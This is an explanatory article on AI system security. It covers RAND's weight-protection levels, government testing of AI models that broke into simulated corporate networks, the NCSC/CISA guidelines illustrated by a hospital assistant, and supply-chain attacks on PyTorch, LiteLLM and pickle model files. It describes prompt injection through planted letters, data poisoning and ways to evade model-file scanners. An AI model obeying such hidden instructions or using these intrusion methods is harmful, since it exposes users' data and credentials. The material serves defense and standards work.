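# Secure engineering of AI systems and the security of AI data centers

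## What there is to protect in an AI system, and from whom

Secure engineering of AI systems means designing, building and running them so that attackers cannot steal, corrupt or misuse them. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security. It also covers buildings, because large models depend on AI data centers. The computers in these facilities consist mainly of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that specialize in the arithmetic AI needs. An attacker may get in over the network, through a supplier, by working for the operator or by physically entering the building. An accidental fire can also stop the whole service.

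The central part of an AI system is its model, which consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the outputs are useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The system also includes data, code, accelerators, user accounts and software tools, each of which is managed by different people and has different weaknesses.

### One model, from data to application

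*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organization RAND, divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and operation. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, goes through all four stages.

In the design stage, a company gathers training data, mainly text. It copies much of this from public websites and buys more from commercial aggregators, so *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) judged that a company has less exclusive control over its training data than over the model itself. The data is stored on the company's own systems or in a rented cloud, where data engineers and suppliers can change it. Anyone who publishes a page that a scraper later copies also contributes to it. The company's other asset at this stage is its knowledge of how to get a better model out of the same chips. This know-how is held in code, documents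 and researchers' heads.

Development is mostly training, the process that produces weights from data. A program running on thousands of accelerators predicts the next fragment of a text, checks the prediction against the real text, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Engineers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and evaluate it, often repeating both steps several times. Throughout, the machines hold the training code, the data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished weights. Researchers can access these, as can the staff who keep the machines running and, in a rented facility, some of the owner's administrators.

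Training produces a set of files called weights, which take up terabytes for the largest models. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to them. Some said the number must fall to the low tens before the weights could be considered secure, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

To deploy the model, operators load copies of its weights into the memory of many accelerators. These may be in several data centers, possibly ones owned by another company. Running the model to answer requests is called inference. Customers send text to a programming interface and get text back, so they can use the model without access to its weights. Their requests are also an asset to protect, because people paste contracts, medical histories and source code into them.

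To put the model into operation, a developer builds it into a product. An email assistant, for example, combines the model with standing instructions, a connection to the customer's mailbox, and tools for searching files and sending messages. A model that acts through tools is called an agent. The product puts the customer's documents within the model's reach, along with the credentials the tools use to log in. It also lets anyone who can send the customer an email influence the system.

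### Three kinds of harm, and what AI adds

Security engineers sort harms by the property that an attack or accident destroys. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, and a thief who copies the weights breaks it. Integrity means that nobody alters something without permission. Data poisoning, which means planting training examples that make the resulting model misbehave, breaks integrity even if the attacker never reads any secrets. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and a power failure in the data center breaks it without exposing or altering any file. Protecting one property can weaken another. For example, a spare copy of the weights in a second city improves availability but gives a thief a second place to steal them from.

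AI systems differ from a bank's systems in how much of their value is held in one set of files, the model's weights. RAND argues for concentrating on weights because they condense the costly computing, data and research that went into the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and pays only for inference, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The owner can't recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The size of the weights gives the defender some help, since terabytes take time to move and cause a visible rise in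 network traffic.

A model's behavior is also harder to inspect than a program's. When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the responsible line of code. A model learns its behavior from data, and no reviewer can read billions of weights and spot the ones a poisoner influenced. Testing can reveal bad behavior, but only on the inputs that somebody thought to try.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved document as one stream of tokens, whereas a careful database programmer sends commands and customer data separately so that the database never executes the data as commands. Anyone who can get text into the model's stream can try to steer the model against the wishes of its user or operator, an attack called prompt injection.

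The hardware also creates problems. Accelerators are expensive, so operators pack them tightly and keep them busy, often by renting them to several customers (tenants) at once. Tight packing makes the site depend on heavy power and cooling equipment, and sharing puts one tenant's code close to another tenant's secrets.

### Working principles

Defenders begin with a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting, from which attackers, and the routes those attackers might take. Without one, "secure" has no definite meaning, because a lock that stops a burglar does not stop an employee with a key.

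Least privilege means giving each person, program or device only the access its task requires. An email assistant that summarizes messages doesn't need a tool for deleting them. If someone hijacks the assistant, the damage is limited to what its access allows.

Defense in depth means placing barriers one behind another, on the assumption that any single one will eventually fail. The barriers have to be independent, because if two of them use the same password, an attacker who steals it can get through both. RAND recommends two independent layers against criminal gangs, four against most state operations and eight against the most determined ones.

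Zero trust is a reaction to office networks that trusted every device inside the building. A zero-trust system verifies the user and device behind each request, wherever it comes from, and grants only the access that request warrants. An intruder who takes over one laptop therefore gains much less than they would on those older networks.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

To specify the attackers in a threat model, much of the AI field uses a scale from the same 2024 RAND report. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that can withstand each class.

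| Level | Operations it should stop | A concrete attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | A hobbyist who fires a known exploit at thousands of addresses and waits for a hit |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts, of moderate effort or with no particular target | A lone professional hacker with a few weeks to spare |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled engineer whose login still works |
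| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | An intelligence agency that runs more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state pursuing one of the handful of targets it wants most |

The OC classes describe operations, so the same agency can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. An OC2 operation is roughly what one broadly capable person could do in several weeks with a budget of up to $10,000 and some equipment of their own, but no existing access to the target. An OC5 operation corresponds to the work of about a thousand people with skills years ahead of anything public.

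A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart all or most attacks of its class, but SL5 is defined more weakly, as a system that could "plausibly" be claimed to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, objects that "likely" has no probability attached, so two companies can both claim SL2 and mean different things.

The scale is based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 routes to the weights and asked how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. An amateur, for instance, might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance. The specialists largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would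 hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

RAND designed its security levels to address the theft of model weights. They don't cover poisoned data, most prompt injection, outages, or misuse of a model through its normal interface. A company could meet SL4 and still have a fire take down its service, or release a model that follows instructions hidden in an email.

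The levels do not measure the protection of know-how either. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) built a separate five-level scale for that, and they consider it reasonable for a company to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Stolen weights are usable immediately. A training method may leak in a single conversation, and it can improve every model the thief builds afterward if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

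### AI on the attacker's side

RAND's classes combine money, staff, skill, time and existing access into a single scale. That was a reasonable simplification when skilled people were scarce and expensive to hire. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on the risks of downloadable models, treats money as a separate factor, partly because AI models succeed at more hacking tasks when someone pays for more computation.

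The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on December 1, 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to get through.

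Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network that imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate Windows account directories for its corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The designers planted no route in. Each model started on a computer with a network connection but no login, and had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research section. It received only that goal.

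Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A lone hacker with RAND's $10,000 budget for an OC2 operation could pay for nearly 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost.

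The conditions favored the attacker, though. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security staff watched the network or responded to alarms, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it was incompatible with the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A configuration error also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking in from outside.

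That error matters less for anyone guarding model weights, because RAND advises them, from SL3 upward, to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, as an insider would. The lack of defenders in the test is a larger limitation. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

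Other tests also show models improving. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier.

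So a lone professional can now carry out some network intrusions that used to require a well-staffed team. RAND's upper classes also include operations that a $168 run does not cover, such as bribing a technician, placing a spy among job applicants or carrying a device past a guard. Companies that sell access to the strongest models also monitor their customers and block attacks, but those controls become ineffective once anyone can download the weights of comparable models. AISI found earlier in 2026 that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them, though it cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. Haigh expects open models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027, and he advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

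## Security at each stage of an AI system's life: the 2023 international guidelines

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 16 other countries endorsed the guidelines, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to them. The guidelines recommend 17 practices covering every stage of an AI system's life, grouped under design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

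The guidelines are mainly for providers, meaning organizations that develop an AI system, or commission one, and put it into service under their own name. This includes companies that build their products on someone else's model. NCSC and CISA make providers responsible for security because users rarely know enough about a system to judge its risks. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should warn users and explain how to use the system safely.

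In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants an assistant that answers staff questions from patient records. When a nurse types "Which antibiotics has this patient reacted to?", the assistant searches the patient's record, sends the relevant passages and the question to a language model, and shows the model's answer with links to the passages. The hospital is the provider, and its nurses and doctors are the users.

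### Design

The first design practice is to make people aware of the threats. Managers need to understand them well enough to decide whether to accept a risk, developers need training in secure coding, and users need guidance on the risks specific to AI. The hospital's nurses, for instance, should know that someone could manipulate the assistant's answer through a letter filed in a patient's record.

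The second is to write a threat model. NCSC and CISA tell providers to work out what would happen to the system, its users, the organization and wider society if an AI component misbehaved or an attacker took it over. They add that sensitive data makes a system a more attractive target. The hospital's threat model might look like this:

| Source of harm | Route | First defense |
|---|---|---|
| A curious employee | Asks about a neighbor's illness | The assistant searches only records that this employee may already open |
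| A criminal gang | Logs in with a stolen password and requests hundreds of records | A second login step and an hourly limit on records |
| An outsider who writes to the hospital | Hides instructions in a referral letter that the assistant later retrieves | The assistant cannot send messages or change records |
| An intruder at the model's supplier | Reads the passages the hospital sends | The hospital removes names and sends only the passages it needs |
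| An outage at the supplier | Leaves the assistant without a model | Staff use the ordinary record search |

None of these routes involves stealing model weights, so the SL1 to SL5 scale would give this hospital little help.

The third practice is to design for security as well as performance, which starts with deciding whether the task needs AI. A database query gives an exact count of the patients on a ward who are over 80, and no hidden instruction can change its result. A language model is better used for summarizing ten years of letters from different clinics.

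The hospital then has to choose whether to train a model, download one and run it on its own computers, or send requests to an outside company's model through a programming interface (API). Training a large model is far beyond a hospital's budget. Running a downloaded model would keep the records inside the building, but the hospital would have to buy accelerators, secure them and keep the software current. NCSC and CISA also advise treating a downloaded weights file as untrusted code, to be scanned and isolated, because loading it can run an attacker's program. With an outside model, the supplier does most of that work, but patient information leaves the hospital. The agencies favor neither option. They tell a provider that uses an outside model to examine the supplier's security and to control what data goes out, for example by making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive.

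Suppose the hospital has two engineers for the project and picks the outside model. The hospital's contract specifies the model's version, and its software replaces names and record numbers with codes before sending any passages. The passages still aren't anonymous, because a rare disease and a date of admission may identify a patient.

NCSC and CISA also want providers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, and to make the most secure settings the default. The hospital's assistant can read records but not edit them, order drugs or send email. A riskier function, such as searching a whole ward's records at once, stays off until a manager turns it on.

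The last design practice is to weigh security when choosing the model. A larger model may give better answers, but a simpler one is easier to interpret when someone has to find out why it gave a dangerous answer.

### Development

For the development stage, NCSC and CISA begin with the supply chain. Providers should hold suppliers of models, data and code libraries to the same standards as suppliers of other software, and have an alternative ready for any critical system whose supplier does not meet them. The hospital can switch to its old record search, which is slower but does not depend on the model supplier.

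The next step is an inventory of assets, including models, data, prompts, user feedback, logs and the results of security assessments. Prompts are included because the standing instructions partly determine how the assistant behaves, so an attacker who edits them can change its answers without touching any code. Assessment results are included because an attacker could learn from them which tricks work. The provider should track versions and be able to restore a known good state. The hospital therefore saves each release as one package containing the program code, the standing instructions, the search settings and the model version identifier.

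Documentation should cover where the training data came from, what the system is for, its limits and likely failures, how long the provider keeps data, and how often someone should review the system. It should also include cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, so an engineer can check that the file in use is the one that passed the tests. The hospital can do this for its own files, but for a model it never holds, it must trust the supplier's version number.

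The fourth development practice is managing technical debt, the problems that build up when engineers take shortcuts. An engineer in a hurry might give the assistant an account that can read every record in the hospital, intending to restrict it after the trial. The assistant works just as well with the broad account, so nobody notices if the engineer never restricts it. NCSC and CISA expect such debt to be high in AI because development is fast and there are few established protocols.

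### Deployment

Before staff can use the assistant, the hospital has to secure the computers it runs on. The NCSC and CISA recommend access controls on models, data and interfaces, and separate environments for sensitive material. The hospital's developers work with invented patient records, and only the live system can reach real ones.

An attacker may copy a model's weights, or send it many queries and use the answers to reconstruct what it does or some of its training data. NCSC and CISA therefore recommend controls on the query interface that detect and block attempts to extract confidential information.

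Release should follow a security evaluation that includes benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. The agencies set no pass mark, so the hospital has to invent its own. Its test might have three parts:

- Clinicians write 300 questions about invented patients and compare the assistant's answers with the correct ones.
- Testers log in as a porter, a nurse and a consultant, and each tries to get records that the role does not permit.
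- Testers plant letters containing hidden instructions and check whether the assistant obeys them.

The hospital might accept a few incomplete answers in the first part but refuse to release the assistant if a single forbidden record appears in the second. The standard is stricter there because permission checks run in ordinary code, which should give the same result every time. The third part is less conclusive, since a model that ignored 50 planted letters may obey the 51st. This is one reason to keep the assistant read-only.

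At the deployment stage, NCSC and CISA also expect providers to prepare for incidents by planning for several scenarios, training responders and keeping offline backups of critical material. Ideally, the most secure setting should be the only one available to users. Providers should also tell users which parts of security are the users' own responsibility and who may see or store what they type.

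### Operation and maintenance

Once the system is running, NCSC and CISA want its provider to monitor both what goes in and what comes out. Logging inputs lets investigators reconstruct an attack, and measuring outputs can reveal sudden or gradual changes in behavior. For every question, the hospital's log records:

- the time and the employee's account
- the question and the answer
- which records the assistant opened and which passages it sent out
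- the versions of the model and the standing instructions
- any request that the permission check refused

This log soon contains a lot of medical information. NCSC and CISA advise treating logs as sensitive data, and privacy law may limit what the hospital can keep. The hospital stores the log where the assistant's account cannot read or alter it, and deletes entries after a fixed period.

Updates to AI systems are harder to manage than updates to ordinary software. NCSC and CISA recommend automatic updates by default, but they also warn that changing the data, model or prompt can change how the system behaves, and they advise treating major updates as new versions. These recommendations conflict if an improved model is installed automatically. The hospital can follow both by installing ordinary security patches automatically and holding back changes to the model or its instructions until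 they pass the release test.

When the supplier offers a new model version, the engineers run all three parts of the test on the old and new versions and read the answers that differ. One ward then uses the new version for a week. If its nurses report more wrong answers, the engineers restore the previous package, which names the old model version. This works only while the supplier still offers that version, so the contract needs to require notice before the supplier withdraws it. NCSC and CISA ask suppliers for versioned interfaces and preview access, which let engineers compare the two versions.

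Suppose an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. because one nurse's account has requested 400 records in an hour. The person on duty suspends the account and switches the assistant off, and the wards go back to the ordinary search. The engineers copy the log before anything can overwrite it. The log shows that the requests came from an unfamiliar computer and that 310 succeeded, and it identifies the patients concerned. The hospital resets the nurse's password, checks whether the intruder used it anywhere else, and tells its privacy officer, who decides whom the hospital must notify. The engineers also compare the running files with the hashes of the last good release before they turn the assistant back on. Afterward they lower the hourly limit, add the attack to the release test, and share what they learned with other hospitals, which is the last of the 17 practices.

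The log shortened that investigation considerably. Without it, the hospital might have had to treat every patient the nurse could look up as affected.

### From advice to requirements

NCSC and CISA wrote most of their practices as descriptions of a well-run organization, using words such as "appropriate" and "if necessary", so an auditor would struggle to fail anyone on them. Several later documents make the advice easier to check.

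The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, builds on the 2023 guidelines. Its 13 principles are divided into numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, although the code is voluntary. The code adds a fifth stage, end of life, when an organization must securely delete or hand over models and data. For most principles, it also names who is mainly responsible: the developer who creates or adapts the system, the operator who runs it, or the data custodian who controls the data. The hospital would hold all three roles, while its supplier would be a developer.

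The UK government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI (2025) published a first version in April 2025 and counted 72 trackable principles under the 13 main ones. It adopted a revised text as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on December 8, 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and most of the code's wording. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Adoption does not make the standard law, and EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry in Estonia's national catalogue, lists no directive or regulation for it.

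The requirement on incidents shows how the wording changed. In 2023 NCSC and CISA wrote: "The inevitability of security incidents affecting your AI systems is reflected in" an organization's response plans. ETSI wrote that developers and operators "shall create, test and maintain an AI system incident management plan", along with a recovery plan. An auditor can ask to see both plans and the record of the last test. Other subjects changed in a similar way:

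| Subject | NCSC and CISA | ETSI | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Treat major updates like new versions | *Should* run a new security test for each major update | Test results for each version |
| Logs | Log inputs to allow audit and investigation | *Shall* log system and user actions | A sample of the log |
| Public training data | Document the sources | *Shall* document where it came from, and *should* give at least the source and the date obtained | The list of sources and dates |

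ETSI's new wording does not specify how often to test an incident plan or what counts as passing. It only recommends retesting after a major update and being able to restore a known good state, so the hospital could skip both and still conform. It also omits a few concrete points from the 2023 guidelines, including offline backups and free audit logs for customers. ETSI covers how to check conformance in a companion document, TS 104 216.

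In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has added AI-specific material to its existing framework for software in general. The resulting document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), applies to those who produce models, those who build systems around them and those who acquire such systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI*. The hospital belongs to the last two groups.

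NIST is also preparing "control overlays". Its SP 800-53 is a large catalog of security controls for any computer system, and an overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. A draft outline from NIST (2026) lists each control with its number, the stages of the AI life cycle where it applies and the attacks it addresses. In the entry on least privilege, for example, NIST suggests separate identities for the training process, the service that runs the model and the program that monitors it, each with access only to particular data. In another entry, NIST calls for vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals in between.

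That level of detail would suit the hospital, but the outline covers only predictive AI, such as a program that forecasts when a machine will break down. A volume on generative AI is due later. NIST had planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by the end of June 2026, but in late October the project page still listed only a concept paper and the outline. By then the page was titled NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

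None of these documents helps much with deciding what to do first, which may be the most pressing question for an organization with two engineers. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) try to answer it in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a RAND publication. They took lists of threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, two groups that study software and machine-learning security, and matched the threats to controls. They then scored each control by adding up the weights of the threats it addresses. If stolen passwords had a weight of 4, hidden instructions 5 and poisoned data 2 (invented numbers), a control that helped against the first two would score 9 and come before one that helped only against the third. The accompanying tool adjusts its advice to the user's answers about their system.

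The scores estimate how much risk a control could reduce. RAND offers the ranking only as a starting point, and the ranking depends on which threats are listed and how much weight each one gets. Eleven of RAND's 15 families of controls, including access control, logging and incident response, appear at all four stages of the life cycle. A small team can reasonably begin with those.

### Does the advice work?

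Much of this is ordinary software security. Four of the five defenses in the hospital's threat model would suit a conventional records system with an outside supplier, and the fifth, denying the assistant the power to act, is an application of least privilege. NCSC and CISA tell readers to apply the guidelines together with established security practice, and the NIST outline assumes that an organization already has a standard set of controls in place. Skipping the ordinary measures because they are not new would be a mistake, since a thief with a nurse's password can steal records without attacking the language model.

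The parts specific to AI are also the vaguest. An engineer can verify that a porter's account cannot open a patient's record, but there is no agreed test for "effective guardrails around model outputs." The threats have changed since 2023 as well. NCSC and CISA wrote only a few lines about AI components that trigger actions, while the draft catalog of attacks in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) focuses on agents. The draft is open for comment until December 18.

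A more serious objection is the lack of measured results. NCSC, CISA and ETSI cite no figure for incidents that the practices prevented. The UK government reports that 80 percent of respondents to its consultation endorsed its plan for a code and a standard, but that figure measures opinion. It would be difficult to compare organizations that follow the advice fairly with those that don't, because the two groups probably differ in money and skill, and many incidents never become public. The records needed for such a comparison are also missing. In November 2026 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarized a meeting of more than 400 people and listed evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the areas for future work.

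Defenders of the guidelines can reply that some practices can be tested without a national study. The hospital can restore its last good release at a quiet time and measure how long it takes, or have a tester request 400 records and see whether the alarm goes off. Such drills show that a control works in one place against one attack, but not whether the full set of 17 practices is worth its cost or which of them a hospital could safely drop.

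The guidance is also largely voluntary, and a company under pressure to release a product can ignore it. Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), used interviews with specialists from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, along with a review of seven US security regimes, to examine what makes firms comply. The regimes covered industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

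Four elements mattered: an organization with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime; clear security requirements; checks such as audits; and penalties, or benefits that the overseer can withdraw. Where one or more was weak, Mitch and colleagues found less compliance and more frequent gaps in security. The 2023 guidelines provide some of the security requirements. ETSI's standard provides more of them and a basis for checks, but neither document comes with penalties.

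Mitch and colleagues compare four security arrangements for developers of the most advanced models. They expect the most security, but also the greatest burden on companies, from rules that the government enforces through inspections, its own attempts to break in, and the power to suspend a company's operations. Making security a condition of selling to the federal government would reach only firms that want that business. An industry certificate would probably have weaker requirements to avoid discouraging companies from joining. They rate self-regulation lowest on both security and compliance. These ratings are the researchers' judgments. The evidence from other industries covers whether firms adopted security measures, not whether they suffered fewer attacks.

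Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms. They recommend requirements in proportion to a firm's risk and capacity. A two-engineer hospital project should not face the same inspections as a company training one of the world's most capable models.

Buyers can provide some of the missing enforcement. ETSI requires an operator to examine an outside provider before working with it, and recommends making sure the provider follows the standard. The hospital could write the standard into its contract, along with the right to see test results and to end the contract without penalty if the provider fails the tests. One hospital has little bargaining power over a large AI company, but a national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals has much more.

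## Code, models and data taken from outside: the torchtriton package and the 250-document experiment

The hospital can put conditions in its contract with a model supplier, but it has no contract with most of the people whose work ends up in its assistant. A typical AI program uses dozens of free packages, which are code that other people publish for reuse, and those packages rely on further packages. A team that runs its own model often downloads the weights too, and companies that train models copy text from the public web. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker alters some of this material and the hospital's or AI company's own computers download it, so the attacker doesn't have to break into either organization.

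### How pip installed the wrong torchtriton

PyTorch is a free library that much of the AI field uses to train and run neural networks. Besides its stable releases, the project publishes "nightly" builds for developers who want the newest changes. In December 2022 the nightly build for Linux required a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own online index.

Developers install Python packages with a program called pip. It normally gets them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can register an unused name. The security blogger adamcysec explains in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* that the command for installing PyTorch's nightly build included the option `--extra-index-url`. This option makes pip search another index as well as PyPI. PyTorch had not registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, so somebody else was able to register it. When pip found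 a torchtriton in both places, it installed the one from PyPI because, according to PyTorch, PyPI takes precedence.

This technique, known as dependency confusion, worked because the package name was unclaimed. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or change any of PyTorch's files.

The false package contained an extra program, which ran when a developer's code imported the package. PyTorch didn't do that by default, so some people who installed the package never triggered it. On machines where it ran, the program collected:

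- the computer's name, the user's login name and some network settings
- environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys
- the system's lists of user accounts and known hosts
- Git settings and SSH keys, which give access to code and to other computers
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder

The malicious torchtriton program skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more. It therefore couldn't steal a large model's weights directly, but a key to the server that stores them would be well under the limit. The program sent the stolen data out in encrypted DNS queries. Computers normally use DNS to look up a website's address from its name, and many firewalls let these queries through.

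PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on December 30, five days after the first affected installs. It told users to uninstall the nightly build and published a command for checking whether a machine had the malicious file. It also took down every nightly package that depended on torchtriton. PyTorch renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and this time registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. Users of the stable releases were unaffected.

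The person who uploaded the false package said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Nobody had verified this, so Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* still advised users to revoke any secrets stored on affected machines.

### A genuine package with stolen publishing rights

In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a genuine and popular package that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 AI models. The hospital might use it so that its engineers could change model suppliers without rewriting the assistant. Machines that run LiteLLM are attractive targets because they often hold access keys for several AI companies.

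The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in the project's build system, the set of computers that tests and assembles each release. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the system always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking the file's hash. When the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, LiteLLM's system installed it. The attackers obtained a publishing token and used it on March 24 to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process.

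Both versions looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets. In version 1.82.7 the malicious code ran only when a program imported the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts. Installing that version was therefore enough to trigger the theft, as Willison pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026).

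PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI staff quarantined the two versions. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the site and provides a more detailed timeline.

PyPI also used the download count to estimate what share of installs were of the newest version. At its average rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed some 260,000 times during the attack. Downloads of the malicious versions were equal to a little under half of that number, so PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 percent of installs did not specify an older version. This assumes that demand that day was close to average.

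The stolen data surfaced months later. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone later broke into that company.

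Attackers can also use stolen keys to infect more packages, because a developer who installs a malicious package may publish packages too. PyPI describes attackers using one victim's publishing token to infect other projects. In November 2026 someone uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's official package for building AI agents, which has about 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the second version appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the attacker still had publishing access. The framework worked normally while the malicious code ran in the background.

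### Model files that can run programs

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and Python carries out those steps when a program loads the file. A step can call a named function with given inputs. An ordinary model file uses this to call a PyTorch function that arranges raw numbers into tables. A malicious file can instead call a function that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs during loading, with the permissions of whoever loaded the file.

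PyTorch used pickle in its standard save format for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function has by default accepted only a limited set of functions and data types. Developers can switch this restriction off, and some do when an old file fails to load. Earlier versions offered the restriction as an option, but researchers found a flaw that let a crafted file run code even with it switched on.

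Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, developed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each table's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the numbers themselves follow the header. For example, an entry might describe a table named "layer1.weight" with two rows and two columns of 16-bit numbers, stored in the first eight bytes of the data. The loader copies those bytes into memory. The format cannot represent a function call, so the loader has nothing to execute.

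The protection covers only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which a user has to allow before the model will run, and that code can do anything a malicious package can. A model may also have learned bad behavior, and storing its weights in safetensors does not remove it.

Many sites scan pickle files for dangerous instructions without loading them. A scanner that works from a list of forbidden functions will miss any harmful function that isn't on the list, and Python offers many indirect ways to run a command. A scanner may also read a file differently from the program that loads it. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanning tool had not flagged. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual format and corrupted the pickle data after the malicious part. Python follows a pickle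 file's instructions in order, so it ran the attacker's code before it reached the corrupted data and reported an error.

A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it rejects any function that isn't on it. A rule that production machines load only safetensors files is safer still. If a team needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it to safetensors on a computer that holds no secrets and has no network connection.

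### Signing a model

A safe file format doesn't show who made the file, but publishers can show this with a digital signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

1. **Hash.** The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
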